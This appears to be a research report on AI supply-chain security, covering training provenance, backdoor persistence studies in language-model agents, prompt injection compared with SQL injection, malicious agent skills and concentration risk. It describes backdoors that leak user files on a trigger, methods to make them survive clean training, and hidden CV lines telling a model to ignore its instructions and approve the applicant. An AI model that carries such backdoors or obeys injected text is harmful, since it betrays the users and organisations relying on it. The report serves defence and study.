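They call this the verifiability gap, and describe training as "inherently non-reproducible". That seems too strong. The causes they list are the order and choice of arithmetic operations, and a developer could in principle fix both by using identical chips and software and doing the additions in a set order. This would slow training down, and whether it is practical for the largest models is an open engineering question. The cost of a second run is a harder obstacle. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for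 the AI Supply Chain* (2025) advises customers to require "reproducible training processes" from companies that host models for them. If Cesarano and Monperrus are right about current practice, few of those companies could comply.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose reducing the part of the process that nobody can check. Preparing the data, converting file formats and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) can all give the same output every time, so anyone with the inputs can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Training would remain, and they mention two possible checks for it.

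One statistical check of a model's origin would be to repeat the training several times, measure how much the resulting models vary, and test whether the suspect model falls within that range. This would catch crude tampering but probably not a careful backdoor, which can require very little poisoned data and leave the model's normal behaviour almost unchanged.

The other check relies on processors that have a protected mode and can sign a record of what they ran. If that record covered all the code and data, it would include the attacker's program, but users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cesarano and Monperrus say that neither check yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

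If engineers got all of this to work, they could catch the attacker in the cluster, much as independent builds would have exposed the SolarWinds intruders. They still couldn't catch an attacker who had posted poisoned text on a website before the developer collected it, because the processors' records would correctly show that the model was trained on the data the developer chose.

### Pinning versions and noticing changes

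Cesarano and Monperrus describe a second gap in versioning. Software projects keep a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package they use, so that anyone can rebuild an earlier version of the system or go back to it. An AI system has other dependencies that no package manager tracks. An adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained on, and a search index works only with the model that turned its documents into numbers. A product's written instructions to the model often depend on the model formatting its answers in a particular way.

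Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a lockfile that covers all of these components. This looks like ordinary engineering for files that a company holds itself, because it can hash an adapter or a search index as easily as a package. Customers cannot pin a model that runs on its provider's servers, because they have no copy of it. The researchers cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers had no way to return to the earlier version. As a remedy, the researchers propose a contract that requires the provider to keep a fixed version available and identify it cryptographically. The obstacle is mainly commercial, and customers of ordinary online services face it too.

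The observability gap is the difficulty of noticing that something has changed and finding out why. When two pieces of ordinary software are incompatible, the program often stops with an error that points to the fault, whereas an AI system tends to keep giving plausible answers. Suppose its answers get worse in the same two weeks that one team rebuilds the search index, another tightens a content filter and a third edits the model's instructions. Response times and error counts look normal, and nothing shows which change was responsible.

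The proposed remedy is to label every answer with the versions of everything that produced it, and to watch for shifts in measures such as answer length or refusal rate. Both can be built, but Cesarano and Monperrus say that mainstream software for running models offers neither. They would help more with accidents than with attacks. If one request in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, the averages will hardly move. The contrast with ordinary software is also weaker for attacks, since SUNBURST ran on customers' servers for months without causing an obvious error.

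### LAION-5B and the search for descendants

The fourth gap is in traceability, the ability to list everything that went into a model and everything people later made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that people stop using and distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible.

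Nobody could produce a list of the models trained on the dataset. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software connected the dataset to those models, or the models to the versions that other people had derived from them. The images made up about 0.00002% of the dataset. A dataset's publisher can delete known bad entries in an afternoon, but deleting them does not change models already trained on them.

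The LAION-5B incident has not been reported as an attack, but after an attack defenders would face the same search for models trained on the affected data. Even the slow Log4j clean-up was easier, because an investigator can search a disk for Log4j's files even without a bill of materials, while nobody can reliably search a finished model for a dataset.

Models also have more complicated family trees than programs do:

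- A fine-tuned model inherits from its base model and from the new training data.
- A distilled model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one, so it inherits from that model and from the questions used.
- A merged model combines the weights of several others and inherits from all of them.
- A quantised model has altered weights but often keeps the original's name.

A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base model, so comparing the two may reveal the connection. A distilled model can have entirely different weights from the model it was trained to imitate, so without records an investigator has much less evidence that the two are related.

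Better records would largely close this gap for new models. Cesarano and Monperrus note that SLSA and in-toto can't yet describe a model with several parents, and that developers have reasons to keep their sources private, such as trade secrets, licence terms and fear of lawsuits. They suggest attestations that disclose only what others need to know, backed if necessary by regulation or contracts. Missing records for older models can't be reconstructed, because repeating the training wouldn't recover what happened the first time.

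### Who keeps such records

CoSAI's supply-chain paper, approved in June 2025, recommends extending familiar tools, including signatures, SLSA and bills of materials, to data and models. It says developers should record each source of training data, along with its version, origin, hashes, processing and the amount of text it contributed. They should also keep a protected record of how much of the mix comes from each source, for instance 80% from trusted material, 15% from news and 5% from forums. An insider who changed those proportions could give a poisoned source more influence without altering any of the text.

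Deciding how much detail to record is difficult. Chuvakin asks whether developers should list the names of datasets or each item in them. A bill of materials that named Common Crawl as a source would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone find a poisoned comment. If it also contained a hash of every document, a developer who learned of a poisoned one could at least work out which models had been trained on it.

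Developers can already sign models using a specification and free software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which describes the specification as ready to use. Support for provenance is less advanced. CoSAI expected later releases of the software to support signed provenance, and *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools, calls trusted records of the training process a future step. OpenSSF was also still planning to add details of training data and hardware.

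There is little evidence that developers use these tools. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of Hugging Face, which found that records of where models came from were widely incomplete and that developers rarely signed them. That study predates the current tools, so the situation may have improved. Chuvakin says Google requires systems for storing and tracking the datasets it uses for AI, though he considers these systems less mature than those for code. He also warns that developers ignore security measures that are hard to use, such as GPG keys, an older method of signing software.

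### Withdrawing a poisoned model

PyPI withdrew the malicious versions of LiteLLM within two hours, and users could go back to an earlier one. Whether a model's developer can do the same depends on when the poison entered. If it entered during fine-tuning, the developer can return to a copy saved before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning with clean data. If it was spread throughout the pre-training data, every saved copy may contain some of it, and the developer has to find the poisoned documents, remove them and retrain the model from the beginning. Finding them may be impossible if the attacker used a method like Bouaziz and colleagues', which leaves no document that reveals the poisoning.

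Open-weight models are the hardest to withdraw. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have made from them.

Models that run on a provider's own servers are the easiest to repair after a compromise. The provider can replace the model, and every customer gets the new one at once without doing anything, whereas after Log4j each company had to update its own programs. The same control lets a provider change the model without its customers' consent, which is how GPT-4's users lost the version they had tested. Neither the easy repair nor the change without consent began with AI, because any online service works this way.

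Retraining is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to keep a suspect model and train the backdoor out of it.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They gave models backdoors, such as writing insecure code when a trigger appeared, and then put the models through safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (reinforcing whatever scores well on practice tasks) and adversarial training (finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training against them). Adversarial training sometimes seemed to teach models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

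Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found similar results for agents in *Malice in Agentland*. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to send users' private information to an attacker when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. In a test of customer-service agents, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. In a test of web browsing, it still worked every time after fine-tuning on the original training data with the malicious examples removed.

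Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The agent's success rate at those tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the score depended only on completing the task, so nothing in the training penalized the backdoor behavior.

These backdoors were unusually strong to begin with. In the fine-tuning experiments, a quarter or half of the data used to plant them was malicious. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from clean fine-tuning. Its backdoored programming agents looked for a comment reading "TEST MODE" in the code they were working on. When they found it, they sent the attacker's server a file that often holds passwords. The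 attack succeeded 100% of the time at first, but only 7–20% after 3,000 rounds of clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then left the success rate almost unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues went on to ask what makes a backdoor last. Let L be the model's loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger strongly calls up the malicious response. One small step of clean training changes it approximately as follows:

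L after ≈ L before − η × (b · c)

Here η is the step size, and the vectors b and c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss, which show how each loss changes as the weights change. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, b · c is positive and learning the clean task also strengthens the backdoor, whereas if they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong or if its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the later training.

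An attacker can arrange both before releasing the model. PersistBD, a method from Zhan and colleagues, does this without access to the developer's training data, but the attacker must know roughly what the developer will use the model for.

| Model size and backdoor | Attack success after clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion, PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
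| 7 billion, ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion, PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion, PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so differences of a point or two mean little. The results for the largest model are less worrying than they look, because a developer who compared the backdoored versions with the original would probably have rejected them. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems, while the backdoored versions solved only 5–7%. The smaller models showed no such loss, because the originals had solved none of the problems.

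Clean fine-tuning weakens some backdoors a great deal and others hardly at all. It isn't clear why Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors lasted so much better, since the two studies used different tasks, triggers and amounts of poisoned data. A backdoor that still succeeds 7% of the time is dangerous in an agent that encounters the trigger many times. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how much of the backdoor remains.

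### Replacing one backdoor with another

Huang and colleagues tested a more unusual remedy. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

The researchers ran 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other runs, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger now set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed most of what was left. When the researchers taught the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Teaching it to point out the known trigger and refuse worked less well, succeeding in 14 of 18 runs. When the attacker had planted several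 backdoors together, teaching the model to carry on still worked in 19 of 21 cases.

These results are better than those clean fine-tuning usually gives, but the researchers, unlike a real defender, knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked. They also found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model that behaved normally, so it is unclear whether later training could bring the backdoor back. Their attackers, unlike those in Zhan and colleagues' work, hadn't tried to make the backdoors last.

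Investigators are in a stronger position once someone has noticed an attack, because they may have examples of the trigger. With enough of these, Kaneko's result on poisoned labels suggests, they can work out the rule behind the trigger and train the model to behave normally on fresh examples. But Kaneko's proof covers only learning the rule, which he points out is a separate task from removing the behaviour.

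### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without looking for it. The method works even against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser had helped prove exist. The paper compares the method to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

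The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from zero after some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three calls were correct, which happens more than half the time. Repeating the process with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs P gets wrong.

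Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that may have a backdoor, such as one that a tax authority buys to screen tax returns.

Now take a model that predicts a number, and suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, so that it changes at a constant rate as each input changes. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input, the defender never asks the model about that input:

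1. Choose two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one. The defender picks them so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers to those two.
3. Draw a line through the two answers and extend it to the suspicious input.
4. Repeat several times and take the median.

The model is accurate on most random inputs, so most of these estimates are good. The attacker can corrupt the answer to any particular input, but can't predict which inputs the defender will use. Testing slight variations of the suspicious input would be less safe, because the attacker could have corrupted the answers to all similar inputs.

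This takes much less data than training a new model. Training a linear model with n inputs from scratch takes at least roughly n labelled examples, while the defender needs none, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n. The drawback is lower accuracy, because extending the line magnifies errors. The defender can guarantee an answer within a distance δ of a clean model's only if the suspect model is usually within δ/(20n) of the truth. With 100 inputs, the suspect model has to be 2,000 times more accurate than the answer the defender wants.

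The guarantee also depends on conditions outside the model. The defender must know how inputs are distributed, and this construction requires inputs spread evenly over a known region. The correct answers must follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of the guarantee for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes short decision trees, and they show that no method can work without some assumption about the data. They don't have to assume anything about the attacker's honesty, and the defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a random sample.

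Language models meet none of these conditions in any way that researchers know how to use. A defender can recover x + y from other sums because addition follows a simple rule, but no known rule gives the right answer to one prompt from the answers to other random prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for models in real use.

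## Text that a running model treats as instructions

A model with clean weights and complete records can still harm its user through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text that a third party wrote. Agents process a lot of text written by third parties, including web pages, emails and replies from other programs.

### Why this text belongs to the supply chain

Some of the text comes with components that people install on purpose. Rescorla explains that the software around the model sends it the user's request with a list of available tools and their descriptions, and the model chooses a tool by reading the descriptions. Many tools run on other people's servers, which agents reach through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Whoever runs the server writes the description. If it includes an instruction to send along the user's private files, that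 instruction reaches the model in the same way as the rest of the description.

Skills are another such component. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, usually with some scripts. When a user's request matches the skill's description, the agent loads the instructions and follows them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares skills to the packages that programmers install from npm, and reports that one directory already listed more than 1.6 million skills. A skill normally runs with all of its user's permissions, so a one-sentence instruction to run a command can do as much damage as a malicious package that runs the command itself.

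*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, counts skills, plugins, tool servers, prompts and configuration files as supply-chain components because they all carry content from one party into another party's system. It also notes that an attacker can plant text long before it takes effect, for instance in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) goes further and says that threats such as hidden instructions in tool descriptions have no direct analogue in traditional software security. This claim is hard to accept as stated, because programs have wrongly treated data as instructions for decades.

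### The comparison with SQL injection

The best-known mistake of this type is SQL injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security specialists wrongly assume prompt injection has the same solution as SQL injection.

Suppose a recruiter's website asks applicants for their names. The site pastes each name into a command written in SQL, the language that databases use. The command adds a candidate to the database with that name and the status "new". An applicant can type a name, then a quotation mark that ends the name early, then more SQL. Nothing in the command marks which text came from the programmer and which from the applicant, so the database runs the whole line and records the applicant as approved for interview.

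Parameterised queries solve this. The program first sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and the database works out what the command does. The program then supplies the name, which the database puts in the blank without interpreting it as SQL. If an applicant tries the same trick, the database stores the entire text as the candidate's name and sets the status to "new". This works however clever the applicant is, because running a command and storing a value are different operations inside the database.

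Now suppose the recruiter uses a language model to judge CVs. The system instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and adds the CV underneath. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The model receives the instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and, as David C writes, only ever predicts the next token.

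Developers put markers between the instruction and the CV, but Rescorla notes that these aren't enough to prevent confusion. Even if an applicant can't forge a marker, the model only processes it as more tokens. Training can make the model likely to treat whatever follows the marker as data, but no separate mechanism enforces this. The recruiter also needs the CV to affect the model's answer, since otherwise the score would be useless. A parameterised query works because a name never affects what the command does.

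David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that has more authority than the attacker and that the attacker may always be able to mislead. Researchers are trying to detect injections, train models to prioritize real instructions, and mark data more clearly. He thinks all three approaches impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

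He is less consistent about how bad this is, saying in one place that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection, and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. His argument supports only the weaker claim. People also hear instructions and quotations through the same ears, and mostly tell them apart. A model that predicts tokens might learn to do so very reliably. But its reliability would come from training, so people can only estimate it by experiment, and attackers can search for the exceptions.

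### How well models resist

Measured attack success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker can learn from failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

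The study used 100 scenarios in which an agent was doing a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, and a tool's reply contained text from an attacker. The attacker's aim was to make the agent do something harmless but unrelated to the task, such as record invented blood-pressure readings. A group of 16 AI agents wrote the attacker's text, saw how the target agent responded and shared notes, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

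The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attack in 66% of scenarios. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in 1%. Results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Weaker attacking models almost never beat Argon within 150 attempts, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios by that point and in 34% by the end. A model that looks safe today may look much less safe once a stronger attacking model is released.

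These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model and because a model might refuse a harmful action more often than a pointless one. But even with those defences on, a different attacker in a smaller test succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with only 25 attempts at each.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for injections in suspicious web pages that a commercial browsing agent had read over the previous year. A panel of AI models judged that 58,036 of the pages contained a working attempt to redirect an agent. The researchers then tested a sample of mostly real injections on seven models, first as written and then with up to 64 attempts to improve each one. The table gives the success rates for five of the seven models.

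| Model | As written | After adaptation | Adapted, to change the answer | Adapted, to change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The low rates in the first column suggest that most people who plant injections on websites haven't put much work into them. All five models were also easier to push into a false answer than into an unwanted action.

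Being able to recognise an attack does little to stop a model from obeying it. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages in two tests, one asking whether the pages contained an injection and the other asking the models to do a task. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it had identified that injection as an attack in the other test. A separate detector can screen pages before the agent sees them, but GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at this job, wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for the purpose did better, with false alarms on 1–7% of pages.

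### Malicious skills and templates

Criminals who publish malicious skills have mostly relied on cruder methods. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public directories for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). An automated search flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords, then examined by hand the 762 that did something odd and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single actor who imitated well-known brands was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills. The directories removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

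Guo and colleagues later collected 703 malicious skills from another marketplace, ClawHub. Two accounts had published 81% of them. In 86% of the skills, the instructions described an ordinary task but presented malware as a prerequisite. One skill, supposedly for Google Workspace, gave the agent a download location for the malware and instructions to run it. The security company Antiy found 1,184 malicious skills in one campaign on the same marketplace.

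These figures are counts of skills and don't show how many people were harmed. They also can't be added together, because the collections may overlap and criminals republish the same skill under new names. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), for example, counted every republished copy separately in its total of 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub.

Guo and colleagues consider most of the skills they collected to be ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new form, but they describe 12 of them (1.7%) as "different in kind" because these attack the agent's goals, identity or order of priorities instead of the computer. One skill rewrote the agent's statement of its own purpose. Another began with a system override notice in capital letters.

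Earlier malicious packages had no agent whose goals they could rewrite, so the target is new. But this report's test is whether older defences would have failed, and against these skills they mostly would have worked. An organisation can read a skill's files before installing it, pin it to one version and refuse updates. Anyone who read the skill with the capital letters would have been suspicious.

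Automatic review of skills is harder. The best scanner in Guo and colleagues' tests caught 98% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, raised only 4 false alarms but caught 22% of the malicious skills. Harmless skills also instruct agents to install programs and use passwords, so a scanner has to judge whether the task requires those steps.

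Attackers can also put malicious text in a model's chat template, as the Hugging Face scan described earlier found in five models. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) showed in the laboratory that an attacker can change a system's answers by altering only two files, the script that handles the model's input and output and its accompanying settings file. The researchers split the condition for the change between the two files, so someone who checked only one could miss it. The attack worked on fifteen models without altering their weights. According to the paper, developers routinely verify weights but protect these smaller files only weakly. Hashing and signing the files would at least show whether someone had altered the publisher's version.

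A recruiter who uses a model to read CVs can't pin each CV to a version that somebody has already checked, because the model is there to read new ones. The same is true of incoming email, search results and replies from a tool server. A developer could store a hash of each tool's description and ask for fresh approval if it changed, but the tool's replies would still be different every time.

### An old problem, and one that people have too

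The "confused deputy" problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy described it in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a protected folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user without access to the folder told the compiler to save output there under the billing file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to do so, overwriting the records.

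Prompt injection can be seen as a confused deputy problem, a kind of flaw that security engineers have known about for nearly forty years. In the classic example, a compiler uses its own authority to write to a file that the user has no permission to change. Engineers can fix this by requiring the user to hand over permission to write to the file along with its name, so the compiler never uses its own authority on the user's behalf. This works because the compiler can keep track of which request came from whom. But when a model has read a recruiter's instruction and an applicant's CV and then asks to send an email, the request may come from either or from a mixture of both. David C therefore says that engineers can mitigate the classical problem but not prompt injection.

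Another reply is that people fall for false instructions too. Guo and colleagues print a phishing email beside the Google Workspace skill, and the two are nearly the same. The email tells an employee to install an urgent update, and the skill tells an agent to install a required program. Companies can't prevent every employee from being fooled, so they limit what any one employee can do, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments.

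This is a good argument that organisations can manage without a cure. But something has still changed, because the recruiter's database had a cure, and organisations lose it where a model takes over part of the database's work. Attackers can also often get access to the same model and practise on it in private until an injection works, which they can't do with a human recruiter.

### Limiting what an agent can do

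Even if nobody can stop a model from being misled, developers can still limit what it can do afterwards. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a company can't read the company's files, so a model that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This rule applies Hardy's remedy outside the model.

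Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more elaborate design in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan to carry it out. Another model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any step that would send it somewhere it shouldn't go. An injected sentence can't add a step, because the plan was finished before any model read that sentence.

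Early tests of defences outside the model are encouraging. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But its task was easier than most because the developer knew in advance which secrets to protect.

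*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which controls an agent's tool use from outside the model. With no defence, standard attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace chat application and 19% in a banking one. With Progent, they succeeded 4.2% of the time on average across three applications. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but it may have been weak, according to the study. There is even less evidence for most other defences. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source recommended a particular safeguard against a particular attack, but the combination had been directly tested in only 278 of them.

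These designs limit what the agent can do. Under Willison and Bista's rule, the recruiter's agent can't open a CV, decide that it is good, check the recruiter's diary and send an invitation on its own. A person has to approve the later steps, or the developer has to move them into a separate program that receives only a score. The agent also can't carry out a request such as "do whatever the building manager's email asks", because these designs prevent outside text from deciding what the agent does. And if the agent asks for approval dozens of times a day, its user may stop reading the requests.

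Developers and users are tempted to grant more authority than a task needs. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites Koc and colleagues, who compared scanners on 67,453 versions of skills and observed that a skill with harmless contents can still be risky if it grants too much authority. An attacker doesn't have to publish a malicious skill if a harmless one already lets the agent delete files and the agent also reads email from strangers.

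Limiting a model's privileges also doesn't prevent it from giving a false answer. Suppose the recruiter's model has no tools and can only return a score from 1 to 10. The hidden line in the CV can't make it leak other applicants' details, but it can still get its author a 10. Rescorla makes the same point about scientific reviewing. In 2025, a researcher found hidden prompts in 18 preprints, and some of the prompts were instructions to give a positive review. It isn't clear whether any of them worked. Changing the answer was the easier goal in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A manager who reads a biased summary of a supplier's contract may sign the contract, using authority that no software had given the model. The manager could check the summary against the contract, but that would use up the time the summary was meant to save.

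By this report's test, prompt injection through text that an agent has to read while running differs in kind from SQL injection. Parameterised queries, when fully applied, stop an applicant from rewriting the recruiter's command, but no one has found an equivalent for models. Least privilege, isolation and human approval carry over from older security and can keep a misled agent from doing much damage, though they protect a recruiter's files better than the recruiter's judgement. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

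## How far one compromise can reach

A hidden line in one CV misleads one recruiter's model, but a backdoor in the model itself could mislead everyone who uses it, for hiring or anything else. People can worry about this reach without claiming that AI has a new kind of flaw.

The argument has four parts: a few models serve very many people, many products are built on the same few base models, one model does many different jobs, and agents have wide privileges on their users' machines.

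### How concentrated AI is

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Two months earlier, it said its models reached more than two million businesses, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported. OpenAI offers several models at a time and releases new ones every few months, so a backdoor in one model would reach only some of ChatGPT's users.

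Developers increasingly build on one family of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and counted the new models that named one of them as a parent. Qwen's share of these rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen also made up about half of the open-weight choices in scientific papers that used a single model family. Downloads are also concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that its 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

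The number of models that descend from Qwen is harder to establish. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, gave 151,448. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Even that is less than a tenth of the 3.27 million public repositories that malspark scanned in November. The 3 billion downloads in Rai's headline are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and run it on all its servers.

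These models also don't have a single common ancestor. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and a backdoor in one could pass only to that model's descendants. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped such families across 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own, so an attacker would have reached far more models by tainting one of those two than any of the other 16. Some descendants might also lose the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning removed most of it in Zhan and colleagues' tests, but hardly any in Boisvert and colleagues'.

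The available figures are an indirect measure of the variety of jobs one model does. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 21.6 trillion a day. One model's share of that may include job applications, medical notes and computer code.

OpenAI also said that Codex, its coding agent, had more than two million weekly users after growing fivefold. A coding agent can usually read its user's files and run commands, and it can often get to the user's stored passwords. Attackers already look for tools with this kind of access. A researcher at Endor Labs told ITPro that TeamPCP had deliberately picked tools, including LiteLLM and the Trivy scanner, that run where valuable credentials are likely to be.

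### A thousand organisations and one component

Security specialists call many organisations' dependence on the same component a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. A monoculture doesn't necessarily cause more failures on average, but it makes organisations more likely to fail at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 organisations each run their own software, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, 10 fail each year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly number typically is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most years have between 7 and 13 failures.

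Now suppose all 1,000 depend on one component, which also has a 1% chance of failing each year. The average is still 10 failures a year, but each year has a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. The standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or just over 99.

| How the 1,000 organisations get the component | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
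| Each has its own | 10 | 3.1 | Practically zero |
| Ten suppliers with 100 customers each | 10 | 31.5 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Two suppliers with 500 customers each | 10 | 70.4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One supplier | 10 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |

Real organisations share some components and not others. If the failures of any two organisations have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always happen together, then:

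standard deviation = √( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

Here n is the number of organisations and p is each one's chance of failing. With 1,000 organisations, the part in square brackets is 1 + 999ρ. A correlation ρ of 0.01 makes it about 11 and raises the standard deviation from 3 to 10, so even a weak correlation has a large effect when there are many organisations.

Insurance depends on failures being spread out. If each failure costs $1 million, an insurer of the 1,000 independent organisations can expect to pay about $10 million a year. With $25 million in reserve, it would run short less than once in 50,000 years. If the organisations share a component, the average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in a year when that component fails.

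Mutual aid has the same weakness. If 10 of 1,000 organisations fail independently, the other 990 can lend them engineers and equipment, but if all 1,000 fail together, each needs its own engineers.

A company may instead keep a backup supplier. If each supplier has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both at once is 1 in 10,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the failures raises that to about 1 in 900. The backup supplier also needs enough spare capacity for all the customers who switch to it on the same day.

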